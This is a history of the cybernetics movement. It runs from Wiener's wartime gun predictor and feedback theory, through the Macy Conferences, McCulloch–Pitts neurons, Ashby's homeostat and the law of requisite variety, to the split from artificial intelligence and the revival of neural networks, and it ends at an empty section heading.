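# The cybernetics movement from Norbert Wiener to Stafford Beer

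## From anti-aircraft fire to a science of feedback, 1940–1953

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1947, after the Greek word for a steersman. Its founders held that the same set of ideas could explain how a thermostat, a hand reaching for a pencil and perhaps a whole society keep themselves on course. The movement grew out of American weapons research in the Second World War and took shape at a series of small meetings between 1946 and 1953. Its most ambitious application came in the early 1970s, when the British management consultant Stafford Beer tried to use cybernetic principles to run Chile's nationalised industry.

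The central idea is negative feedback, a form of control in which the gap between the present state and a goal drives action that reduces the gap. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the set temperature and keeps the heating on while the room is too cold. A helmsman compares the ship's heading with its course and turns the wheel to reduce the difference. The correction works whatever caused the error, whether an open window or a cross-current.

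Feedback can also make an error grow. Suppose a ship is 4 degrees off course and each correction removes half of the remaining error. The error falls to 2 degrees, then 1, then a half. If each correction instead swings the ship back by two and a half times the error, the ship goes from 4 degrees off on one side to 6 on the other, then 9, then 13.5, changing sides each time. Engineers call this oscillation "hunting", and delays in the loop make it more likely. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) gave the example of ships' steering engines, in which too abrupt a correction makes the rudder overshoot further each time until the mechanism breaks down.

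### The anti-aircraft predictor

In 1940 Wiener was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was looking for war work. He found a problem that suited him in the aiming of heavy anti-aircraft guns. At long range a shell took some 20 to 35 seconds to reach its target, so the gunner had to aim at where the plane would be. The usual method was to measure the plane's position and velocity and assume it would continue in a straight line. But Wiener explained in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942) that tracking instruments have errors and no pilot flies perfectly straight through moving air. An error that was negligible when the gun fired could cause a miss by the time the shell arrived. In December 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, which paid for much of the country's weapons research, gave Wiener a contract, and he hired an engineer,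 Julian Bigelow, to work with him.

Their first designs suffered from hunting, or oscillation around the correct value. A circuit that accurately predicted a straight path would overshoot enormously when the plane turned, and refining the circuit made the overshoot worse. The best compromise between accuracy on smooth paths and stability on rough ones depended on how planes usually flew, so Wiener turned from geometry to statistics.

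His method began with a record of a plane's position at one-second intervals. From this he computed autocorrelations: for each lag, the average product of a value in the series and the value that many seconds later. These averages measure how far the recent past is a guide to the near future. With them he could choose the weights *w* in a sum of the latest readings,

predicted *x*(*t* + 20) = *w*₀*x*(*t*) + *w*₁*x*(*t* − 1) + … + *w*₁₀*x*(*t* − 10),

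so that the average squared distance between the predicted and the true position came out as small as possible. Wiener knew that the squared distance was a poor measure of gunnery. A shell that bursts 100 yards from a plane is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away, yet the second counts for far more in the average. He kept the measure because he could do the mathematics with it.

Bigelow built a laboratory apparatus in which a spot of light crossed a wall and an operator chased it with a second spot, using a deliberately misleading control. The predictor then forecast the operator's movements. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories tried it in July 1942 and recalled "the feeling of having my mind read", according to Mindell's history of control engineering, *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996). Warren Weaver, who ran the committee's work on aiming guns, considered it a miracle but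 wondered whether it was a useful one.

Wiener tested his method on recordings of two real flights, courses 303 and 304, supplied by an Army board at Camp Davis in North Carolina. He compared it with a much simpler device by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories, which extended a straight line from an earlier position of the plane through its present one. If the earlier position is 10 seconds old and the forecast reaches 20 seconds ahead, the predicted position is three times the present position minus twice the earlier one. Wiener compared three versions over about 165 seconds of each flight and counted any burst within 40 yards as a hit.

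| Method | Hits, course 303 | Hits, course 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Bode, remembered point fixed at the start | 6 | 35 |
| Bode, remembered point 10 seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| Bode, with Wiener's statistical correction for sideways error | 23 | 49 |

The last row is a hybrid. Wiener had tested his own predictor alone six weeks earlier, against the ten-second rule, and it won by 43 hits to 41 on course 303. On course 304 it lost by 48 to 53. The loss mattered more, because he had taken the weights from course 303, and a predictor has to work on flights other than the one that supplied its statistics. (The ten-second rule scores 41 hits on course 303 in the first report and 22 in the second, and Wiener gave no reason for the difference. Neither count gives his method a clear lead.)

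Bigelow lost faith in the method before Wiener did. In November 1942 Weaver noted that Bigelow saw no practical use for it in gunnery at that time and doubted that Wiener could bring himself to say so. Wiener did say so three weeks later, blaming chiefly the plane's freedom to change course while the shell was in the air. He advised the committee to concentrate on devices that were quick to make and simple to use. He added that two flights were too few to design from and that a proper study would need tens or hundreds. The committee ended the project in January 1943, after spending just over $30,000 on Wiener's two contracts. Mindell nevertheless traces much of the post-war mathematics of filtering signals from noise to the report Wiener wrote for the second contract. Wiener himself acknowledged that Andrei Kolmogorov in Russia had reached an essentially similar method somewhat earlier.

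### Purpose as the correction of error

Wiener and Bigelow had come to think feedback also governs voluntary movement. Someone picking up a pencil wills the result without choosing which muscles to contract, and the nervous system continually reduces the remaining gap between hand and pencil. If so, the loop should sometimes fail the way steering engines do. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, then at Harvard Medical School, whether any patients overshoot when they reach for something and fall into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that doctors knew the condition well, called it purpose tremor, and often found it with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

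The three men built a general theory on this. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs alone, leaving its internal structure aside. They then sorted behaviour by a series of divisions:

- Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone.
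- Active behaviour is either purposeful or random.
- Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback along the way. A frog striking at a fly moves too fast for any signal from the fly to alter the stroke.
- Behaviour with feedback may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba merely follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be.
- Prediction has orders. The cat foresees one path, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee two.

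"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A clock has no purpose of its own, although its maker had one, because it moves towards no final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose, and engineers had already coined the word "servomechanisms" for such machines, which steer themselves to a target by negative feedback.

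Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the definition was vague, and they put more weight on a narrower term. They called behaviour teleological only when negative feedback controls it. Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. The new definition avoids this problem because an existing error causes the correction that follows. It also allows a fully deterministic machine to be teleological.

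Their best illustration was the patient with cerebellar disease. At rest, the patient shows no obvious disorder. When asked to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the patient swings it more and more widely as it approaches, and the water spills. A machine that tracks a moving light and overshoots at every turn behaves the same way, as does the ship whose error grows from 4 degrees to 13.5. The three men suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

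That was a good analogy, but it had no numbers. Rosenblueth and Wiener got some in 1946 from experiments on cats. They loaded a thigh muscle until a tap would set it contracting rhythmically, a pattern physiologists call clonus, and then calculated its frequency with the methods engineers used for hunting in servomechanisms. Wiener reports a calculated rate of about 13.9 contractions a second and observed rates from 7 to 30, mostly between 12 and 17. He called the agreement excellent, but he and Rosenblueth held back publication until they could repeat the work. The result is decent evidence that a spinal reflex loop oscillates as a feedback circuit would, but much weaker evidence about voluntary purpose, the subject of the 1943 paper.

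Philosophers objected to the definition. In 1950 Richard Taylor of Brown University argued that it covered almost anything. Najafi and Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, recounts the dispute. If a clock runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, it has reached a definite relation in time to another event, so the breakdown could be called its purpose. A brick that falls from a building and kills a passer-by would also seem to qualify, as would a roulette wheel with a lead weight on its rim. Wiener and one of his colleagues replied that the weighted wheel was indeed purposeful, but that it was passive, whereas a guided missile was active.

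The reply concedes more than it had to. Under the 1943 scheme only active behaviour could be purposeful, so a passive wheel could not have a purpose. The scheme already excluded the brick, which does not supply the energy of its fall. The clock is a harder case because it runs on its own stored energy, and the broad definition gives no good reason to exclude it. The narrow definition does exclude it, because no signal from midnight ever corrected the clock's movement. Taylor's examples are therefore a strong objection to the three men's definition of "purposeful" but only a weak one to their definition of "teleological". They leave open whether error correction is all that people mean by purpose. Wiener did not change his position on that question, and held that humans, as objects of scientific study, were no different from machines.

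### Wiener's book and the wartime enemy

*Cybernetics*, which Wiener published in 1948, extended the argument from purpose to communication. Engineers had treated controlling machines and sending messages as separate fields. Wiener argued that both deal with the message, a sequence of measurable events spread over time, and that in principle it doesn't matter whether wires, levers or nerves carry it. A message carries information only if it could have been different, so the theory had to be statistical. Wiener's unit of information was a single decision between two equally probable alternatives, an idea that Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and the statistician R. A. Fisher reached at about the same time. He also linked information to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and treated information as negative entropy. He described many of the nervous system's activities as circular,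 running out through the muscles and back through the senses, and so no longer saw it as a self-contained organ that takes in sensations and sends out commands.

Wiener was more cautious about society. When the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to apply the new ideas to the social and economic troubles of the day, he declined. He argued that statistical prediction needs long runs of data collected under steady conditions, which societies do not provide. For example, steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process do not belong in one series.

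The book and the meetings around it drew wide public attention. By 1950, *Time* and other popular magazines were presenting the cyberneticists as leaders of a coming fusion of man and machine. The ideas spread so fast among engineers that Wiener, in the preface to the 1961 second edition, feared that a book whose notions had once seemed shocking would now look trite. According to Galison, cybernetics became hugely popular in the United States and then faded fairly quickly, while the Soviet Union first rejected it and later promoted it almost to a state philosophy.

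Historians have since disputed the book's account of where the ideas came from. Mindell points out that Wiener rarely cited work on feedback later than James Clerk Maxwell's nineteenth-century paper on governors, although Bode, Harry Nyquist, Harold Hazen and others had published on the subject before 1940. Engineers were also already discussing the human being as part of a control loop. Hazen wrote to Weaver in May 1941 that the committee should study the human operator as a servomechanism. A year later a Bell Laboratories engineer analysed a gunner's eye, brain and muscles as part of a negative feedback circuit. On this evidence, Wiener generalised a way of thinking that many engineers already shared, and could publish it while they were still bound by secrecy.

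Galison's criticism is about meaning more than priority. The gunner could neither see the enemy pilot nor talk to him, so Wiener treated pilot and plane as a single machine, known only by its movements. Galison argues that this picture spread to the Allied gunner and then to human intention in general, until the field imagined everyone as it had first imagined the "cold-blooded mechanized Enemy Other." Some of the evidence supports him. Cyberneticists still used goal-seeking torpedoes and self-aiming guns as stock examples well into the 1950s.

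The order of events fits less well. Hazen's letter concerned American operators, and it came before Wiener's first recorded remarks on the human being as a feedback element, in the spring of 1942. Najafi and Galison describe a predictor that learned each pilot's habits from scratch. In the Camp Davis trial, however, Wiener fixed the weights in advance, and the pilots flew roughly straight courses on an American range. He told Weaver that deliberate evasion at high altitude was not worth trying to predict. The war certainly supplied the problem, the money and thousands of engineers who understood feedback. It is harder to establish that the concept retained an image of the enemy, and Galison himself allows that Bateson, who used feedback to describe family and social life, was not trying to kill anyone with torpedoes.

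### The Macy Conferences

The movement's main forum was the Macy Conferences, ten meetings on feedback in living and social systems that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for between 1946 and 1953. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, chaired all of them. Frank Fremont-Smith of the foundation set the format, in which about twenty people met for two days to give informal papers, discuss them at length and eat together. The core group at the first meeting, in New York in March 1946, had twenty-one members. They included Wiener, Bigelow, Walter Pitts and John von Neumann from mathematics and engineering, the physiologists Rosenblueth and Ralph Gerard, and the anthropologists Bateson and Mead. The psychologists Kurt Lewin and Heinrich Klüver, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld also attended. The only philosopher, F. S. C. Northrop, seldom spoke again after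 finding that the group had little interest in his subject.

The early meetings were by all accounts the liveliest, but they are the hardest to reconstruct because nobody published proceedings of the first five. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, the surviving records are mainly a retrospective that McCulloch wrote on the first three, fragments of crude recordings, and notes by Mead in a private shorthand that no one can read. Proper transactions began with the sixth meeting, in 1949, when the group made the physicist Heinz von Foerster its editor. He found the series' official title, which referred to circular causal and feedback mechanisms, too long, and when he proposed replacing it with Wiener's new word, "cybernetics", Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

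Participants argued throughout the series about whether the brain is analogue or digital. In his summary for the last meeting, McCulloch defined an analogue device as one that represents a number by the size of something continuous, such as a voltage, and a digital device as one that represents it by a pattern of distinct stable states. In 1943 he and Pitts had built a logical model of the brain on the fact that a nerve cell either fires or does not. Gerard objected at the first meeting that the brain's operations are much more analogue than digital. In 1947 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler argued that perception depends on continuous fields in the cortex, and McCulloch and Pitts attacked him for having no evidence. Gerard raised the question again in 1950, to general frustration. Klüver thought both sides were too abstract to explain how anyone sees.

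In 1953 McCulloch, who was both chairman and a party to the dispute, recorded it as resolved in his side's favor. He wrote that discrete action was the only way nervous components could normally handle so much information, but conceded that readers would find the consensus more often in his statement than in the transactions.

Von Neumann had pressed for a geneticist, and Max Delbrück came to the fifth meeting, in the spring of 1948, as a likely permanent member, but he never returned. He later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane", but he said this to the historian Steve Heims in the 1960s, and the first day had been devoted to language, far from his own field. Gerard's complaint carries more weight because he kept attending. He warned in 1950 that the group had grown overconfident, that publicity was inflating its claims, and that its members were relying on mathematical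 models that no experiment could check. Wiener and von Neumann had told the first meeting that their theories would be useful in economics and politics, yet according to the American Society for Cybernetics, neither discipline was represented at any of the ten meetings. Wiener and von Neumann had both stopped coming by 1951. W. Ross Ashby, the English psychiatrist who built the self-adjusting machine he called the homeostat, attended only once, in 1952.

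By then the subject of the meetings had shifted. The members had decided that the important thing in problems of feedback is the information a signal carries about the outcome of an action, and that the signal's energy hardly matters. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles centred her criticism on this step in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She argued that the group came to treat information as a pattern that stays the same whatever carries it, and so separated it from the bodies in which it always exists. The debate of 1951 partly supports her. The British physicist Donald MacKay presented a theory of information in which he tried to include meaning, and those who wanted to leave meaning out generally won such exchanges. In his own summary, McCulloch divided every signal into a physical aspect and a "mental, formal, or logical" one.

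But the same summary repeatedly discusses the body. It covers cardiac flutter, burning pain after nerve injury and the memory organ of the octopus, and it gives the power that one proposed memory mechanism would draw, about 0.02 of the brain's 24 watts. Hayles's charge fits the mathematical theory of information better than it fits the physiologists who argued about it in that room.

After seven years, McCulloch wrote, the group agreed on the definition of feedback, the conditions under which it becomes unstable, and its use in explaining reflexes, posture and goal-seeking movement. He thought most members also accepted that similar loops stabilize small, isolated communities, though the evidence for this came mainly from anthropologists' reports. The group could distinguish three kinds of memory storage but could not explain how the most important one worked. It had reached no satisfactory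 view of Zipf's law, a proposed regularity in how often rare things occur. At one conference, the members had grown so tired of far-flung uses of feedback that they agreed to drop the subject for the rest of the meeting. McCulloch wrote that their consensus had never been unanimous, and that their most notable agreement was that they had come to know one another better and learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves". He hoped that by the end of the session they would also agree to use the phrase "quantity of information" very sparingly.

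## Machine models of the brain and the split from artificial intelligence, 1943–1969

Negative feedback explains how a system keeps to a goal once its parts are connected correctly, but not how a brain reasons or comes to have the right connections. Between 1943 and the mid-1950s, several members of the movement worked on those questions by designing machines, some only on paper and others built from magnets, valves and relays.

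### The logical neuron

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, reduced the nerve cell to a switch that either fires or stays silent. It fires when the number of excitatory inputs active at the same moment reaches its threshold and no inhibitory input is active. Every signal takes the same fixed time to pass from one cell to the next, and the connections never change.

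A cell like this can do simple logic. If it has two excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2, it fires only if both were active a moment earlier, which is the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 1, either input is enough, which is OR. If the second input is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, the cell fires only if the first input was active and the second was not.

McCulloch and Pitts used an illusion to show how to design a net that produces a specified behavior. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels warm, but one that stays there feels only cold. In their net, the neuron for warmth fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and was silent two steps ago. The neuron for cold fires only if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. Six cells are enough: two receptors, two intermediate cells and the neurons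 for warmth and cold.

McCulloch and Pitts proved that every net without loops computes some expression made of AND, OR, AND NOT and delays. They also proved that every such expression can be computed by a net, provided the expression is false when all the inputs are silent, because these neurons never fire without input. Nets with loops are much harder to analyze, since an impulse can circle indefinitely and so carry a trace of something that happened at any time in the past. McCulloch and Pitts added, without giving the proof, that a net with a tape to read and write on can compute exactly the same things as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer from 1936.

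John von Neumann thought this result remarkable, and in his 1945 design for a computer he called the logical elements neurons. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he stated the result in general form, saying that a finite network can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. Anyone who says that no mechanism can perform some mental function must therefore be unable to describe that function exactly.

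But von Neumann also saw that the theorem helps little with a real brain, because it sets no limit on the size of the network and a complete description may be out of reach. People recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps or are only a patch of shading, and a list of everything that counts as a triangle would be very long and imprecise. He suspected that the simplest definition of visual resemblance might be the wiring diagram of the visual brain.

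The largest omission was learning. McCulloch and Pitts believed that learning makes permanent changes to the nervous system that survive sleep, convulsions and coma, yet their nets were fixed. They showed that a fixed net could formally imitate such changes. For example, if a connection starts to work only after the cells on both sides of it have fired together, a fixed net can replace it with a loop in which activity starts circulating at that moment and never stops. They said they did not think learning happened this way. The substitution let them keep their theorems, but it did not explain why the changes an animal undergoes usually improve its behaviour.

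### A machine that builds itself

In the same lecture, von Neumann considered how organisms can reproduce without becoming simpler, and even become more complex over long periods of evolution. This is puzzling because a machine that makes another machine seems to need both a full description of the product and the equipment to build it, so the product ought to be simpler than its maker.

His answer was a machine in four parts, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* sets out:

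- a constructor, which builds any machine whose blueprint it receives
- a copier, which duplicates a blueprint
- a controller, which switches the other two on in turn
- a blueprint of the constructor, copier and controller together

The controller has the constructor read the blueprint and build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the blueprint, and gives the duplicate to the new machine. The offspring is complete and can reproduce in the same way.

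The constructor follows the blueprint as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. If the constructor had to build everything from instructions, the blueprint would have to contain a description of itself, and that description another, without end. Copying the blueprint avoids this regress. It also allows change to accumulate, since an accidental alteration to the blueprint passes to all later generations. Living cells turned out to use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

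Von Neumann died in 1957 with the work unfinished. According to lecture notes from Binghamton University, he was looking for a threshold of complexity above which machines can reproduce and perhaps grow more complex. His colleague Arthur Burks completed the detailed design, a pattern on a grid of simple cells, and published it in 1966. The design proves that a machine can reproduce itself, but it does more than reproduction requires. A critic quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that a machine can copy itself without being able to build everything else.

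### The homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, W. Ross Ashby (1952) took up a question that the logical neuron had left open, which was what kind of mechanism could change itself for the better. His example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk into the fire, spit at it or stalk it, but later it settles at a comfortable distance, even though none of its parts contains any knowledge of fire.

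His answer was the homeostat, which he built in the late 1940s. It has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to how far its magnet has swung from the centre. The incoming currents push each magnet one way or the other, which changes the current its unit sends out and so moves the other magnets. Depending on the settings for the direction and strength of each connection, the magnets either come to rest at the centre and return there when someone pushes them, or swing outwards faster and faster.

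A second mechanism deals with the runaways. When a magnet swings past about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a switch in that unit steps to the next of its 25 positions. Each position gives the unit new connection values, which Ashby had taken from a printed table of random numbers. The switch steps again every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back within the limit. Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby called this property ultrastability, meaning that the system changes its own internal connections until it is stable again.

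In one trial Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung away from the centre, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to work. He reversed the connection again, and three settings failed before the fourth held. He then tried a change he had not thought of when he built the machine. With three units running, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, and its switches stepped until they reached settings that worked. When he lifted the fibre off, the system became unstable again, so the new settings had depended on the fibre.

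Ashby compared this with an automatic pilot wired backwards to the ailerons. An ordinary automatic pilot would keep increasing every roll. An ultrastable one would do so only until the roll passed its limit, and would then try different connections until the plane levelled out, provided the plane survived the attempts.

Ashby was frank about the faults of his own machine, the homeostat. It either succeeds completely or fails, whereas a puppy grows steadier day by day. It loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to a second, whereas a child who learns what two times three is does not forget two times two. It also has no defence against sudden danger, because it adapts only when a magnet is pushed to its limit, and nothing does this before the danger arrives. Ashby took this last fault as evidence that the model was right, since animals also get caught in traps. That is weak support,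 because almost any device that learns only from trouble would have the same fault.

Size was the most serious problem. Ashby imagined a system of 1,000 variables, each with a 50% chance of becoming stable in any given second, and compared three ways the whole system might stabilize.

| How the variables settle | Average time |
|---|---|
| All in the same second | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
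| One after another, each keeping its place | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| All separately, side by side | 2 seconds for each, about 11 for the slowest |

(Ashby printed 8 minutes for the second case and half a second for the third, which do not follow from his own formulas. The corrections make no difference to the argument.)

In a fully connected homeostat, a change to any part disturbs all the others. A big system can adapt in a reasonable time only if its parts can settle separately and keep what they have gained, as a crystal grows by adding one molecule at a time. Ashby put the number of nerve cells in the human brain at ten billion, so the brain cannot be a large homeostat of this kind. But wholly separate parts cannot coordinate, and the tongue, for example, has to take account of the teeth. Ashby therefore devoted the rest of the book to systems whose parts are connected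 at some times and independent at others. The homeostat shows that blind trial and error can produce adaptation in a small system, but Ashby's arithmetic implies that a brain must adapt mostly by other means.

### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) examines how well any regulator can perform, whatever its mechanism. It measures performance in terms of variety, the number of distinguishable states a system can take. A good regulator keeps variety in the outside world from reaching the things it is meant to protect. For example, if someone in an air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can tell that the day is getting hotter, the air conditioner is regulating poorly.

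Ashby described the problem as a game played on a table. A disturbance determines the row, and the regulator responds to that row by selecting a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator's goal is to produce as few different outcomes as possible. Ashby added the condition that no column contains the same outcome twice, so a single response never gives the same result for two different disturbances.

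Here is a case with six disturbances and two responses.

| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | d |
| 2 | **b** | e |
| 3 | **c** | f |
| 4 | d | **a** |
| 5 | e | **b** |
| 6 | f | **c** |

With the choices in bold, the regulator holds the outcomes to three, *a*, *b* and *c*, which is the fewest possible. Each outcome appears at most once in a column, so with two columns it can cover at most two disturbances, and six disturbances need at least three outcomes. In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, at least *r*/*c* outcomes remain. If variety is measured as a logarithm, the division becomes a subtraction, so the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. This is the law of requisite variety, which means that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter.

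Ashby stressed that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a fact about tables, so no invention can overturn it, and it applies only where the table meets the condition. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that a bacterium copes with many dangers using just two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. That is a fair objection to Ashby's slogan that variety can destroy variety, but he had already allowed for such cases. If each response gives the same outcome for up to three disturbances, two responses may be enough to hold all six disturbances to a single outcome, because the world itself absorbs some of the variety.

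The condition matters most in the law's more ambitious applications. Ashby concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany came to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although he said this would have to be tested in the future. His conclusion assumes that one order from a dictator cannot deal with many disturbances at once, which the theorem does not prove. Stafford Beer later made the law the basis of his theory of management.

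### Tortoises and the Ratio Club

Ashby belonged to the Ratio Club, a British group that the physiologist John Bates founded in 1949 to discuss how machines might reproduce mental abilities. Turing, the statistician I. J. Good, the physicist Donald MacKay and the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter were also members, and McCulloch was a guest at the first meeting. Asaro writes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the club differed from the Macy Conferences in its interest in building working machines.

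The most famous of these were Walter's tortoises of 1948 and 1949, small wheeled robots with a light sensor. A tortoise wandered until its batteries ran low, then steered towards a bright light over its hutch, recharged through contacts there and set off again. The public loved them, and they appeared at the Festival of Britain in 1951. Asaro calls them theoretically trivial. They had no map of the room and no plan, but their simple circuits produced behaviour that looked purposeful.

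In *The Cybernetic Brain*, his history of the British movement, Andrew Pickering finds a different kind of science in these machines. Most modern scientists, he argues, try to represent the world accurately so that people can control it. Walter and Ashby treated the brain primarily as an organ for acting in a world too complex to know in full, and they built devices that coped with surprises they had no model of. Nothing in the homeostat, for example, represented the glass fibre. Pickering's reading fits the machines better than it fits the books. Ashby wrote in the preface to *Design for a Brain* that he had aimed to accept only what he could state in mathematical form, and his law of requisite variety is a theorem.

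### A new name and a new method

In August 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer's work on "artificial intelligence", so the name predates the 1956 meeting. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), they conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

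McCarthy later gave two explanations for the name "artificial intelligence". In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays on the field, he wrote that one reason was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid either accepting Wiener as a guru or having to argue with him. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalled that he and Claude Shannon had collected papers for a volume under the modest title *Automata Studies*. Many of the papers seemed to him disappointingly pedestrian, so this time he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". The explanations are compatible, but McCarthy wrote the second more than thirty years later and, as he said, without looking at documents.

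The proposal breaks less sharply with cybernetics than the first explanation suggests. One of its seven topics is "Neuron Nets", where it cites Pitts and McCulloch. Two of its four signatories, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester, had worked on simulated nerve nets, and Minsky had built a machine that learned with one. Cybernetics also included digital models, such as the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, alongside analogue feedback. The historian Ronald Kline, who used unpublished archives to study the meeting's origins, describes the relations between cybernetics, automata studies and artificial intelligence in the 1950s as complex. His book *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) suggests another motive for a new name. According to the summary in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, cybernetics suffered from being a field of study, a worldview, a buzzword, a fad and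 a theory of automation all at once.

The change of method owed more to the digital computer. The 1955 proposal observes that if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make a computer simulate the machine. A researcher with a computer did not need to build a homeostat. McCarthy recalled that Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby, MacKay and even von Neumann did not think in those terms, and that programming as the key to the subject got its first public emphasis at Dartmouth. (Turing had made the point in 1950, but few people in the field had read him.)

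People came to the meeting for short visits at different times and did no real joint work. Only Arthur Samuel and the team of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had results from running programs. Samuel's program learned to play checkers, and the team's Logic Theorist proved theorems in logic. Logic Theorist treated a proof as a path through a tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches. It became the model for symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence with programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules.

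Symbolic AI became dominant over the next decade, partly through institutions. *Conjoined Twins*, a *Communications of the ACM* article on the history of AI and computer science, describes how McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon founded the three leading American centres, at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. The Defense Department's new research agency, ARPA, funded the work without review by committees of established scientists. The leaders then defined the field around symbolic methods. Newell recalled that the people who studied continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering, and the AI people in computer science. By citation counts, however, work on neural networks was more prominent than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, which suggests that the split in method came several years after the name "artificial intelligence".

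### *Perceptrons* and the return of neural networks

The best-known neural network of those years was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. Its basic unit is a McCulloch–Pitts neuron with an adjustable weight on each input. The unit fires if the weights of the active inputs add up to at least the threshold. Unlike the nets of 1943, the perceptron could learn, because a simple rule shifts the weights a little towards the right answer after a wrong one.

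Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert examined its limits in *Perceptrons* (1969). The simplest limit is that no choice of weights makes a unit fire when exactly one of its two inputs is active and not otherwise. Let the weights be *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *θ*. The unit must not fire when neither input is active, so *θ* is greater than 0. It must fire for each input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each at least *θ*. Their sum is then at least 2*θ*, which is more than *θ*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are active.

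Two layers of neurons solve the problem easily. One cell fires for "the first but not the second", another for "the second but not the first", and a third fires if either of them does. McCulloch and Pitts could have drawn that net in 1943. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train the cells in the middle, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be fruitless. Symbolic work already had the laboratories and the money when their book appeared. Many accounts blame the book for the decline of neural networks, but Communications of the ACM treats it more as a celebration of the shift to symbolic work than as its cause. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers cited work on neural networks much less often than symbolic work.

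Neural networks came back in the 1980s with backpropagation, a method that calculates which way to change every weight in a many-layered network to reduce the error in its output. This gets around the obstacle Ashby had found. The homeostat could detect only that a setting had failed, so it had to try another at random. Because backpropagation calculates a direction for each weight, it can improve billions of them together in small steps. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained this way.

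Artificial neural networks descend partly, and directly, from cybernetics. McCulloch and Pitts introduced the artificial neuron and the idea that a network of such units could do whatever a brain does. Minsky, who helped found the rival school of symbolic AI, told McCarthy that McCulloch and Pitts had influenced him but that Wiener and von Neumann had not. Symbolic AI also had a link to cybernetics through Simon, whom *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists among the people Ashby influenced.

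The link to feedback is much looser. The 1943 paper mentions error-reducing loops only in passing, near its end. Training a network reduces the gap between its output and a target, as a thermostat does, but the mathematics is calculus and draws little on Wiener's theory of prediction or Ashby's random switches. The networks also run as programs on digital computers, the approach McCarthy argued for. The Open University's *Conclusion*, a teaching text on the two traditions, says that cybernetics has returned under new names because it studied active bodies in changing surroundings. That description fits robots better than networks trained on text, which have no bodies to keep in balance.

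## Wiener's warnings about learning machines, 1947–1964, and their use today

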